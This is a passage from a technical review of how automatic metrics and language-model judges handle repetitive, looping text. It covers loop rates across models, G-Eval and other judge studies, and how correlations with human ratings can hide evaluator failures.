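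This method depends on unigram entropy ranking generators in the same order as the true variety of their output. Franca and Tong's list of 400 common words is a counterexample. It has the highest unigram entropy in their comparison, but the program produces the same list every time, so its output has no variety.

Nobody had to optimize that list against the scoring model. Franca and Tong also tried other lengths, and across a range of them the perplexity was between 4.73 and 7.14, far below the 17.1 of human text, while the unigram entropy stayed within the range of trained generators. The output of the 400-word version, which had a perplexity of 19.6, begins ", the. to of and a in that- is for on". Plaid, a trained model with almost the same perplexity (20.7), produced readable advice about computer viruses.

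Trained models show a milder form of the same problem. Franca and Tong gave two diffusion models, CoBit-M and ELF-B, more refinement steps, which would normally be expected to improve their output. The perplexity of both models' output eventually fell below that of human text, but the output moved further from human writing on a separate measure based on how texts mention people and things and connect their sentences. ELF-B repeated more tokens within each text, while CoBit-M's texts became more like one another.

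CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity of the 12 trained generators in the main comparison, at 19.3, but it came last on average across six measures of similarity to human text. Its unigram entropy was 5.39, close to the human value of 5.48, so checking entropy did not reveal the problem. Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences different outputs share, was 0.545 for CoBit-M and 0.050 for human text.

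Franca and Tong also tried to correct perplexity for repetition across outputs. They measured the entropy of the token at each position across outputs, and divided perplexity by the exponential of that entropy. The correction removed the advantage of the repeated list, whose tokens never vary. But the program that copies the first half of each text into the second half then scored better than every trained diffusion model. The copied tokens vary across outputs as much as the originals do, so the correction counts their variation in full. A researcher who uses this correction would still need to check for repetition within each text.

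### How often current models loop

These cases matter because current models still loop. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) provides one of the larger counts, based on 256,000 outputs from 16 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models received only a short neutral opening, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark, without the markers that normally set up a chat, and could then write up to 4,096 tokens.

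Kwon and Zou counted an output as degenerate if it met three conditions:

- It contained a phrase of at least 10 characters.
- The phrase occurred at least five times in a row.
- The repeated part made up at least 5 percent of the output.

By this definition, 1.9 percent of outputs from DeepSeek models and 10.3 percent of outputs from Qwen models were degenerate. The models' tokens were sampled at random from the more probable options, so loops can occur even when a system doesn't always take the most probable token. More than 96 percent of the loops continued until the model reached the token limit.

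Different model families repeated different material. Qwen models often repeated polite phrases such as "let me know", while the GPT-OSS models from OpenAI repeated code formatting. Some loops from Llama models contained links to personal social media accounts. An evaluator that detects one of these patterns could still miss another.

The true rates are probably higher, because the definition excludes a paragraph that occurs four times, a loop in which a number changes with each copy, and all reworded repetition. But few people use these models without a chat format or a request. With the usual format, the models tended to reply briefly and ask what the user wanted, which leaves little room for a loop. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of what users encounter.

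Cardoso and colleagues report how often models loop when reading text from images of printed and handwritten pages. They work for Dharma-AI, which developed the models they tested. They trained these models partly on pairs of outputs in which the rejected one contained a loop, and this reduced the rate of loops by up to 87.6 percent compared with the same model before that step. The two finished models still looped on 0.40 and 0.20 percent of the benchmark's pages. At the lower rate, a model reading a million similar pages would loop on about 2,000 of them.

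Rare loops can also be expensive, because a looping model does not produce the token that ends its answer. It keeps generating text until it reaches its length limit, taking up memory that other requests need. Cardoso and colleagues found that one looping request can nearly double the computing time and cost of the group of requests it belongs to.

With Chen and Wang's results included, these figures range from no loops in one small model's prose to 21 percent in its structured outputs. The range reflects differences in tasks, models, length limits and definitions, so an average of the published rates would have no clear meaning. A developer needs to count loops in their own system's output on the task in question.

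Even a low rate of looping matters when a program keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs and the evaluator gives repetitive text higher scores. If each output has an independent 1.9 percent chance of looping, the chance that at least one of eight loops is 14 percent. At 10.3 percent, it is 58 percent. Loops probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower these chances on average but make them much higher for those prompts.

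No figure is available for how often an evaluator gives a high score to a loop that a model produced by itself. GLIMMER shows that UniEval can do this but gives no rate, while Kwon and Zou counted loops but did not test whether evaluators detect them. Their full collection of outputs is public, so a researcher could score each degenerate output with and without the extra copies of the repeated text. For UniEval, the loop would have to start within the first 1,024 tokens, and the coherence question would have to be reworded to leave out the source document.

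## Whether prompted language-model judges catch repetition

UniEval's developers trained it to answer a few fixed questions. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate a text or compare two texts, so a developer can change what it assesses by editing the prompt. The judge usually receives the whole text at once, including every copy of a repeated sentence, so the averaging that keeps UniEval's fluency score high does not apply. But the repetition may still not lower the judge's rating.

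### How G-Eval turns a prompt into a score

G-Eval, an LLM judge from 2023, originally used GPT-4. Its prompt begins with a rubric that names and defines a quality and sets a scale, such as 1 to 5 for coherence. The model uses the rubric to write a list of evaluation steps, which for coherence might include checking whether each sentence follows from the one before. These steps then become part of the prompt for every text. They can affect whether the judge checks for repetition, because the model might or might not add a step about repeated content when the rubric does not mention it.

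G-Eval does not simply take the rating that the model considers most probable. It weights each possible rating by its probability:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Here is a made-up example of a summary before and after one of its sentences is repeated:

| Summary | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.58 |
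| With a repeated sentence | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.25 |

The most probable rating is 4 in both rows, so reporting only that rating would hide the change. A developer without access to the probabilities can instead use random sampling to generate several ratings and average them.

Other judges compare two texts and choose the better one or declare a tie. A comparison may make repetition easier to detect when only one text has any, but if both texts loop, one can still win. The order of the texts can also affect the choice, so careful testers present each pair in both orders.

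### Duplicated sentences and Qwen3.5-27B

In the CHORD study, Liu and colleagues also gave their duplicated passages to two LLM judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B, the model CHORD uses. One was G-Eval with SummEval's definition of coherence, adapted to passages without a source document. The other, a direct judge, rated each passage from 0 to 10 for "logical consistency, discourse flow, and overall quality". It had to give the score before a one-sentence explanation, so that the explanation could not influence it. Neither the direct judge's prompt nor SummEval's definition of coherence mentions repetition.

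The table shows standardized responses, for which a value near 0 is no more than the ordinary variation between sets of human text.

| Change to the passages | Direct judge | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence duplicated | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 40.0 | 49.2 |
| Sentences reordered | 28.1 | 41.4 |
| Contradictions added | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.6 |

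This is the best evidence that a capable judge reacts to blatant repetition even without being prompted to. UniEval's fluency score hardly changed on the same passages. The judges also reacted more to duplicates than to contradictions, but that difference is less informative because the duplication affected every sentence, while the contradictions affected at most three sentences per passage.

The ratings are much more likely to have fallen than risen, although the responses do not show which. In another part of the study, the direct judge rated LangFlow's texts 3.44 points below human text on average, a standardized response of 36.3. If its ratings of human text varied about as much in both tests, a response of 42.6 is a shift of about four points. The ratings could have risen that much only if the original passages averaged 6 or less, and the judge would then have rated passages far higher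 when they said everything twice.

The average drop in score doesn't show how often a judge misses repetition. A fall of four points could mean that every passage lost four points, or that half lost eight and the other half lost nothing because the judge missed the repetition. A developer who wants to reject individual looping outputs needs to know the miss rate, which the study does not report. The judges' published results also cover only one underlying model and only the heaviest level of duplication, so they don't show how the judges would respond to a single repeated sentence in a long passage.

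The direct judge also rated free generations from the study's six language models. It ranked LangFlow last, with an average of 0.52 out of 10. GPT-2 Large averaged 2.02, and human text averaged 3.96. Perplexity would wrongly place LangFlow almost level with human text and GPT-2 Large well above it, so the judge avoided both mistakes. Repetition may not be the reason, because LangFlow's texts have other faults that a judge could penalize.

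The average of 3.96 for human writing is surprisingly low. Liu and colleagues cut these samples to exactly 512 tokens, so some probably begin mid-article or run from one article into the next. A developer who rejected every text below 5 would have rejected much of this human writing.

### Redundant wording and confused criteria

Judges react much less to mild repetition. Hu and colleagues tested three judges from 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for evaluation. They mainly asked whether a judge given a definition of one quality rates only that quality.

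The study used 1,000 good texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, and 18 damaged versions of each. Each kind of damage was meant to affect one quality and any broader quality that includes it. GPT-4 wrote most of the damaged versions from hand-written examples. The judges rated the texts from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, writing a short analysis before each rating. Each rating was an average of ten samples.

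In this test, "repetition" means redundant wording within a sentence. In one example, a man can get a tablet "cheaper at a lower price" and will "call and ring up" a friend. This is milder than a duplicated sentence and much milder than a loop.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average ratings fell after some of these changes, when the prompt contained the most detailed definitions:

| Change | Quality it was meant to affect | Fall in fluency | Fall in coherence | Fall in overall quality |
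|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant wording | fluency | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Unusual word order | fluency | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Sentences swapped | coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Wrong connecting words | coherence | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Spelling mistakes | grammaticality | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.70 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | non-contradiction | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.09 |

Redundant wording lowered the fluency score by only 0.20, although the detailed definition of fluency listed duplication as a severe problem. It lowered the simplicity score slightly more, by 0.27.

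The ratings for fluency and coherence were also hard to tell apart. Swapping sentences should affect coherence and not fluency, but it lowered both by about the same small amount. Spelling mistakes lowered coherence more than 20 times as much as wrong connecting words did. When a fact conflicted with the source, every rating fell by at least 2.5 points, including simplicity.

This confusion could help a judge penalize loops. If one obvious fault lowers all the ratings, a looping text may get a low fluency score even when fluency is defined only for individual sentences. But a developer could not tell from the low score whether the problem was repetition, grammar or a false statement.

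GPT-4 was somewhat more sensitive to redundant wording than GPT-3.5. Its rating of overall quality fell by 0.37 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for spelling mistakes. Grammatical errors and factual conflicts also affected its ratings of unrelated qualities even more than they affected GPT-3.5's. The score from COMET-QE, an older neural evaluator for translations that needs no reference, changed by 0.00 on the same scale for redundant wording, though these texts were not translations.

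Human annotators did not count redundant wording against fluency either. They told Hu and colleagues that repetition is common and easy to ignore. The study used only one text from each of four collections, with four annotators per text, so it is weak evidence about readers in general. Still, it suggests that a judge may not be wrong to lower its score only slightly for a phrase like "cheaper at a lower price".

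Two differences could explain the contrast with the CHORD study. Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, is probably a better judge than GPT-3.5, and duplicating every sentence is a far more visible fault than adding a few redundant words. Hu and colleagues published their damaged texts, so a researcher could tell these explanations apart by giving the same texts to a current model.

### Prompts that name repetition

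Telling the judge to penalize repetition is an obvious remedy. Hu and colleagues nearly test it, because only some of their definitions of fluency mention repetition.

GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same way with all of the definitions. Hu and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on the quality's name and what it had already learned about that name. The more detailed definitions did help it somewhat to distinguish one quality from another. But the comparison pools all 18 kinds of damage, so it does not show how mentioning repetition affected the ratings of repetitive text.

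In the same study, explicit instructions to use only the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Asking the judge to list the problems before rating the text, or to check its first rating against the criterion and revise it, helped to varying degrees, but neither method worked well in general.

Two papers from 2026 use much stronger wording about loops. One of them, *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), studies pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its parameters and makes loops more common. For one Llama model, removing part of each layer raised the share of looping outputs from 5.9 to 12.4 percent with random sampling. FOCUS and RePAIR are training methods that reduce the problem.

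The judge, GPT-120B, compares two continuations of a Wikipedia passage. Its prompt ranks "Less degeneration and repetition" first, above style, coherence and plausibility, and includes an instruction to penalize loops heavily. If the judge's preference changes when the order of the two texts is reversed, the comparison counts as a tie.

The next table shows the judge's choices alongside the loop rates that Lee and colleagues measured in the same setup. A text counts as looping if a repeated sequence covers at least 30 percent of it. Unlikelihood training and DITTO are older methods for reducing repetition. The baseline trains the pruned model to imitate the original one.

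| Systems compared (A against B) | Looping texts, A and B | rep-4, A and B | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against FOCUS | 7.3% and 1.7% | 10.0% and 3.8% | 40.1% | 19.8% | 40.1% |
| FOCUS against FOCUS with RePAIR | 1.7% and 0.6% | 3.8% and 1.9% | 36.0% | 22.6% | 41.4% |
| FOCUS with unlikelihood training against FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.8% and 0.6% | 2.4% and 1.9% | 34.6% | 24.7% | 40.7% |
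| FOCUS with DITTO against FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.5% and 0.6% | 2.4% and 1.9% | 37.4% | 24.3% | 38.3% |

In the first row, the baseline looped about four times as often as FOCUS, yet a judge told to put repetition first preferred each equally often.

Loops are too rare to decide most comparisons. If they occur independently in the two systems, the baseline's text alone loops in about 7.2 percent of pairs, and FOCUS's text alone loops in about 1.6 percent. A judge that always rejected the looping text would give FOCUS an advantage of 5.6 percentage points from these pairs. The judge may have missed some loops or preferred the baseline slightly more often in the other pairs. Chance could also explain much of the difference between this figure and the judge's actual margin, since a margin based on 1,000 pairs is uncertain by five or six points.

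The prompt makes repetition the top priority, so the judge is partly another measure of repetition, although Lee and colleagues present its win rates as evidence of quality beyond what repetition counts capture. They could show whether the judge catches repetition by reporting its choices separately for pairs in which exactly one text loops.

The other paper, *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026), proposes a way to prevent loops by weakening persistent patterns in a model's internal state while it writes. It uses a judge to rate single texts on scales from 0 to 10 for coherence, style and the amount of new information. The rubric puts repetition loops in the lowest band, 0 to 2.9, and lists redundancy as a reason for a score between 5 and 6.9.

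However, their judges received only texts that had not collapsed, because the purpose was to check that the method does not harm normal writing. The results therefore cannot show whether the judges would have given loops the low scores the rubric requires.

Two judges can apply the same rubric very differently. On the same 1,000-token texts from ordinary sampling, DeepSeek-R1-14B gave an average of 7.21 for new information and GPT-5-mini gave 2.51. In the rubric, a 7 means good forward motion, while 2.51 falls in the band for loops and other major failures. A developer who rejected texts below 3 would keep most of them with DeepSeek-R1-14B and probably discard most with GPT-5-mini.

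GPT-5-mini's low scores may be justified if some of the texts it rated kept restating an idea without looping word for word. Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe this milder kind of collapse. In one example, a text about Heidegger calls one thing after another "a fundamental aspect of Dasein's being". Human ratings of the texts GPT-5-mini scored would be needed to determine whether its stricter scores are right.

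Scores for 4,000-token texts hint that both judges react to such repetition. At a temperature of 1.0, only 6 percent of ordinary outputs avoided collapse, and those outputs received average scores for new information of 5.03 from DeepSeek-R1-14B and 2.00 from GPT-5-mini. At a temperature of 1.2, 55 percent avoided collapse, and their averages were higher, at 6.69 and 2.73. The outputs that avoided collapse at the lower temperature were probably closer to looping, but they may also have differed in other ways.

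Neither paper ran its judge without the prompt's wording about repetition. A direct test would apply two prompts, identical except for that wording, to the same texts with and without repeated sentences. It should also include texts with legitimate repetition, such as song lyrics, because a strongly worded instruction could make the judge penalize those too.

### What the judge needs to see

A judge's output also depends on what else its input contains. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026), written by employees of the company Hosho, reports experiments on seven datasets in which only the material shown to the judge changed. The errors in these datasets are mostly unsupported claims, mistranslations and failures to follow instructions.

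For these errors, giving the judge the source document mattered more than the choice of judge. In one test, three judges decided whether a document supported a claim. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but did worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

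Unlike some other faults, repetition is visible in the candidate text, so a judge does not need the source article to find it. The judge may still need the user's request to decide whether the repetition is a fault, since some users ask for a refrain or for several versions of one sentence.

To catch repetition, a judge may also need the text that came before the continuation. Lee and colleagues' prompt includes the two continuations but not the opening passage. If a model copied a sentence from that passage, the judge could not detect the repetition.

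Kumar and colleagues also tested prompts that state the requirements the text should meet. This gave the language-model judge its largest fall in false alarms, 3.59 per error-free answer, but all of the improvement in finding real errors came from adding the source. If repetition works the same way, naming it in the prompt would mainly reduce false alarms and would not help the judge find more loops. That is only a guess, because the errors in their test depend on outside information and repetition does not.

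### Length, padding and small judges

Repetition makes a text longer, so a judge that favors long answers could reward it. Hu and colleagues report that earlier work found that LLM judges prefer longer responses. They suspect that this preference and the judges' weak reaction to redundant wording both arise because the judges' training data contain so much repetition that models learn to accept it.

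Their own figures do not show that GPT-4 simply rewards length. When it rated overall quality, adding a sentence that the source did not support lowered the rating by 0.82, deleting a sentence lowered it by 0.77, and redundant wording lowered it by only 0.37. GPT-4 could still prefer longer text, since it may have penalized the added sentence for being unsupported.

The CHORD result supports the same conclusion. Duplicating every sentence roughly doubles a passage's length, yet the ratings very probably fell. If so, any bonus for length was too small to make up for such obvious padding. The bonus could matter more when padding rewords a point, because that is harder to recognize.

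Most of these tests use short texts. Lee and colleagues had their models write 100 tokens, the CHORD passages have at most 400 words before duplication, and Hu and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for long texts. Real loops often start late and continue for thousands of tokens. A judge that receives only the beginning of such an output will miss the loop, just as UniEval misses loops that start after UniEval's input limit.

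Long inputs may also make faults harder to find. When Kumar and colleagues hid the true source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge caught fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. This drop is small, but the test covered only factual errors in answers of normal length, so it may not show how well a judge would catch a repeated paragraph in a very long answer.

A developer can afford to run a small judge on every output. Prometheus, the smallest judge in the tests by Hu and colleagues, did worst. It responded least reliably to the intended faults and hardly distinguished one quality from another. Hu and colleagues suggest that its small size and GPT-4-generated training data may both be responsible. Prometheus is based on Llama 2, so its results may be a poor guide to small models from 2026.

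The finding that a cheap judge with the source beats an expensive one without it does not show that a cheap judge can detect loops. The expensive judge in those experiments lacked information that skill could not replace. When the task is to detect repetition, both judges have the evidence they need, so differences in skill may matter more.

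## How well the scores agree with human judgements

Developers usually defend an evaluator by showing that its scores agree with human ratings. They take texts that people have rated, score them with the evaluator, and calculate how similar the two rankings are. UniEval did well by this standard in 2022, and some later evaluators have done slightly better. But few of the rated texts seem to loop, so an evaluator's scores can agree well with human ratings overall and still rank looping text near the top.

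### Ranking texts and ranking systems

Spearman's correlation compares ranks, so the evaluator's scale does not matter. Suppose there are n texts without ties, and d is the difference between a text's rank in the human ratings and its rank in the evaluator's scores. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's tau is instead the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.44 means the evaluator and the judges agree on the order of 72 percent of pairs.

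One set of ratings can produce several correlations. With SummEval, a researcher can calculate a summary-level correlation by ranking the 16 summaries of each article separately and averaging the correlation over the 100 articles. Ranking all 1,600 summaries together gives a dataset-level correlation. For a system-level correlation, the researcher averages each summarizer's scores and then ranks the 16 averages.

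System-level correlations can be high even when the scores of single texts are unreliable, because averaging over many texts removes much of the noise. These correlations matter when a developer is choosing between two summarizers, but filtering outputs or keeping the best of several depends on how well the scores rank single texts.

### UniEval's results in 2022

Zhong and colleagues reported these summary-level Spearman correlations on SummEval's 1,600 summaries:

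| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| CTC, relevance version | 0.402 | 0.366 | 0.299 | 0.428 | 0.374 |
| CTC, consistency version | 0.223 | 0.415 | 0.335 | 0.166 | 0.285 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |

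CTC, from 2021, estimates how well the information in two texts matches, and has a separate version for each dimension. UniEval had the highest correlation on every dimension except relevance, where the CTC version built for relevance was 0.002 higher. The paper's main figure, a correlation 23 percent higher than BARTScore's, is the ratio of UniEval's average correlation to BARTScore's.

UniEval's Kendall's tau with human judgements was 0.442 for coherence and 0.371 for fluency, which were strong results for 2022. Ignoring ties, this means it put about 28 percent of pairs of texts in the wrong order for coherence and 31 percent for fluency, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

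For dialogue, Zhong and colleagues used 360 rated replies from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations in which the speakers receive background facts. Groundedness is the use a reply makes of those facts. The main rival was USR, a dialogue evaluator from 2020. These are again Spearman correlations:

| Evaluator | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
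| UniEval | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| USR | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.403 |
| CTC, engagingness version | 0.257 | 0.325 | 0.525 | 0.404 | 0.378 |
| BERTScore | 0.209 | 0.233 | 0.335 | 0.317 | 0.273 |

With 360 replies, a correlation of 0.6 could easily be off by about 0.07 in either direction by chance, so UniEval's lead over USR is unlikely to be luck.

A score can correlate with human ratings even if it handles repetition badly. Writing a reply twice doubles its engagingness score, yet that score's correlation with human ratings is 0.605, presumably because few of the 360 replies contain repetition. UniEval's fluency score cannot detect a duplicated sentence, yet it had the highest correlation with human fluency ratings on SummEval.

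### Later results, and results on other texts

CoUDA raised the correlation for coherence a little. On SummEval, Zhu and colleagues report a summary-level Spearman correlation of 0.600 for CoUDA and 0.567 for UniEval without the source article. G-Eval reached 0.470 with GPT-3.5 and, according to its own developers, 0.582 with GPT-4. CoUDA, a trained model with only 233 million parameters, therefore did at least as well as a judge based on a far larger model.

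The size of CoUDA's lead over UniEval depends on how the correlation is calculated. At the dataset level, CoUDA's correlation with human ratings was 0.656 and UniEval's was 0.587. That gap is about twice as large as the one at the summary level, though the summaries and ratings were the same.

Results vary much more between collections of text. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, compared three reference-free evaluators with five reference-based ones on eight datasets. These are some of their dataset-level correlations for coherence:

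| Collection | UniEval | BARTScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.592 | 0.408 | 0.333 |
| Newsroom (news summaries) | 0.458 | 0.623 | 0.221 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 0.380 | 0.046 | 0.309 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 0.221 | 0.006 | 0.260 |

BARTScore was the best of the three on Newsroom but almost useless on dialogue. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a conversation allows too many good replies for the underlying model to predict them all. UniEval's correlation on Topical-Chat is far below the 0.613 that Zhong and colleagues reported in 2022, probably because they used a version trained on dialogue, while Sheng and colleagues used the version trained on summaries for every dataset.

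UniEval's scores agreed even less with human judgements on controlled generation, where a model has to write about a given topic or in a given tone. UniEval had not been trained on this kind of text. *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis* (Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.006 on controlled generation, compared with 0.298 on dialogue and 0.341 on summaries. A developer therefore cannot assume that a correlation measured on news summaries will hold for stories, reports or a chatbot's answers.

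### How two loops can hide in a good correlation

Suppose people have ranked 100 texts from best to worst, and the two worst are loops. An evaluator ranks the texts exactly as people do, except that it puts the two loops at the top. The other 98 texts each move down two places and contribute 98 × 2² = 392 to the sum of squared differences. Each loop moves up 98 places, so together they contribute 2 × 98² = 19,208. The total is 19,600, and

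ρ = 1 − 6 × 19,600 ÷ (100 × 9,999) = 0.88

That correlation is far higher than any UniEval has achieved, and Kendall's tau would be even higher, at 0.92. But a program that used this evaluator to choose the best of the 100 texts would choose one that repeats itself in a loop.

For k loops among n texts, the formula simplifies to 1 − 6k(n − k) ÷ (n² − 1). With 100 texts it gives:

| Loops wrongly placed at the top | Spearman's correlation |
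|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.04 |

A correlation can therefore expose the fault if loops are common enough, but it does not show that loops are the cause, because real evaluators make many other errors. Suppose an evaluator's ranking of the 98 ordinary texts has a correlation of 0.50 with the human ranking. The correlation for all 100 texts is 0.53 if the evaluator correctly puts the two loops at the bottom and 0.41 if it puts them at the top. Published correlations for different evaluators often differ by that much for other reasons.

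Averaging over articles can hide a rare loop. If an evaluator ranks a looping summary first among an article's 16 summaries and orders the rest perfectly, the correlation for that article drops to 0.65. If this happens for only 2 of the 100 articles, the average correlation is still 0.99.

How much a validation set can show about loops depends on how many it contains, and the correlations for UniEval are reported without that count. The average rates of repetition in SummEval are low enough that each system could have produced a few looping summaries, but not many. Guan and Huang's small set of repetitive and reasonable stories is a rare validation set built around repetition.

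The human ratings used to validate some newer evaluators have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues validated CHORD on a 2021 collection in which people compared texts from eight GPT-2 settings (four model sizes, each with two kinds of random sampling). None of the settings always chose the most probable token, which is the method most likely to produce loops. On this collection, perplexity correlated at 0.88 with the ranking of systems by how human-like their texts were.

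That figure is for perplexity scored by how close it is to the value for human text, so it does not support the more common practice of preferring the lowest perplexity.

Preferring the lowest perplexity can also produce a good correlation with human judgements. In the CHORD study's blind comparison, annotators chose between human text and text from six generators. The human text's share of judgements exceeded the model's share by 15 percentage points for each of the two GPT-2 models, 60 for ELF-L, 65 for SEDD-small, 95 for LangFlow and 100 for MDLM. The Spearman correlation with this margin is 0.93 for the direct judge based on Qwen3.5-27B and 0.81 for perplexity. However, LangFlow's perplexity was almost the same as that of human writing, even though one of its printed samples is a loop.

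The difference between 0.93 and 0.81 could easily be due to chance, because there were only six generators and ten pairs of texts for each. The correlation also excludes the human text, so it doesn't reflect perplexity's most obvious error, which was scoring GPT-2 Large far above the human text.

### Recognizing poor text

Sheng and colleagues conclude that reference-free evaluators can recognize poor text but may be unreliable for good text. The claim about poor text seems to contradict the evidence that evaluators can miss loops, since a loop is very poor text.

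To test whether evaluators' scores distinguish poor text from good, Sheng and colleagues divided texts into good and bad by their human ratings and compared the scores of the two groups. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the groups in the share of texts scoring below any one threshold. It runs from 0 to 1. UniEval's fluency scores on SummEval had a KS distance of 0.78, so at the threshold that best separated the groups, the share of disfluent summaries scoring below it was 78 percentage points higher than the share of fluent ones. UniEval's distance was 0.62 for coherence and 0.70 for consistency, while BLEU's was at most 0.21 across the three qualities.

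They also ran two perturbation tests on summaries that people had rated at least 3 out of 5. When they reordered the sentences, UniEval's coherence score fell for 79 percent of the SummEval summaries and 67 percent of the Newsroom ones. When they made verbs disagree with their subjects, its fluency score fell for 95 and 76 percent, respectively.

Neither test adds repetition, and the poor summaries in these collections have whatever faults their summarizers happened to produce. The results show that UniEval recognizes text with those faults. Its score can still fail to reflect the repetition when a good sentence is looped, so the two findings are compatible. But the claim that these evaluators recognize poor text is too broad, and it could mislead a developer who wants to use UniEval only to reject the worst outputs.

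In SummEval, the scores of all three reference-free evaluators and BERTScore tended to agree less with human ratings for systems that people rated higher. For each system, Sheng and colleagues calculated the average human rating and the correlation between an evaluator's scores and the human ratings of that system's summaries. Across systems, these two numbers were negatively correlated for all four evaluators.

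If nearly all of a system's summaries deserve a rating between 4.5 and 5, the remaining differences between the ratings are small and partly noise, so even an excellent evaluator's scores would correlate weakly with them. A low correlation on good summaries therefore does not prove that the evaluators are less accurate on good text. Whatever the cause, a small difference in score between two good summaries is weak evidence that one is better.

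Sheng and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings for 50 random texts before using an evaluator on a new task, and checking that their Spearman correlation with the evaluator's scores is above 0.3. This can reveal an evaluator that is useless for the task, but 50 texts give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured correlation is 0.3, the true one could plausibly be from about 0 to 0.5.

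The check is much weaker at detecting that an evaluator misses loops. If 2 percent of outputs loop, a sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing none. Even if the sample contained six, an evaluator that was otherwise perfect could rank them above the other 44 texts and still pass, with a correlation of 0.37.

### Telling systems apart

Ni'mah and colleagues asked whether evaluators that correlate better with human ratings are also better at distinguishing systems. They again used the KS distance, now between the scores an evaluator gave to two systems' outputs. For each dataset they chose an easy pair of systems, with very different human ratings, and a hard pair with similar ones.

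On the hard pair from SummEval, the KS distance was 0.145 for the human ratings and 0.269 for UniEval's scores. On the hard pair from Newsroom, it was 0.163 for the human ratings and more than 0.4 for BLEU, BERTScore and UniEval. Ni'mah and colleagues conclude that automatic evaluators can distinguish systems better than people can.

A larger distance is useful only if it reflects a difference in quality. BLEU's good results on Newsroom, for example, depend on the kinds of systems in the dataset. Some copy sentences from the article, and others write new ones. BLEU tends to score the newly written summaries near zero, and people happened to rate them lower too, at 2.5 on average against 3.85 for the copied ones. If people had preferred the newly written summaries, BLEU would have separated the two kinds equally well but in the wrong order. In Persona-Chat, humans wrote both sets of replies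 in the hard pair, so it is unclear why an evaluator should separate them.

The KS distance, like the standardized responses in the CHORD study, has no direction. Suppose system A often loops and system B never does. An evaluator that rewards loops would separate them clearly and could score higher on this test than an evaluator that ignores loops.

Ni'mah and colleagues also compared how people and evaluators ranked the systems. In controlled generation, BERTScore and CTC had low correlations with human ratings and small KS distances, but their rankings were closer to the human one. Perplexity separated good texts from bad best on one of the controlled-generation datasets, but its ranking did not match the human one.

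UniEval barely distinguished the systems in that dataset. When people compared two of them on relevance to the requested topic, they preferred one of them in about 95 percent of cases, but UniEval's relevance score favored that system in only 52 percent. The correlations on SummEval did not reveal this problem. A researcher who wants to rank systems needs to check the metric's ranking against human judgements on the same kind of text.

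### How MAUVE's correlation depends on the protocol

MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. In 2021, its developers reported that its scores correlated strongly with human judgements, but Liu and colleagues analyzed the same judgements in 2026 and found almost no correlation.

The judgements are 3,240 comparisons between texts from the eight GPT-2 settings and human writers. Annotators chose the text that was more interesting, the one that made more sense and the one that was more human-like. A Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into one strength per system. If two systems have strengths a and b, the first should win a share a ÷ (a + b) of their comparisons. The correlation is then between the eight systems' strengths and their scores from the evaluator:

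| Evaluator | Interesting | Makes sense | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE with GPT-2 vectors | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| MAUVE with ELECTRA vectors | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CHORD | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Changing the vectors MAUVE uses moved its correlation with human judgements of human-likeness from −0.21 to 0.90, with the same texts and human choices. In 2023, He and colleagues also found that MAUVE agreed best with people when it used ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words.

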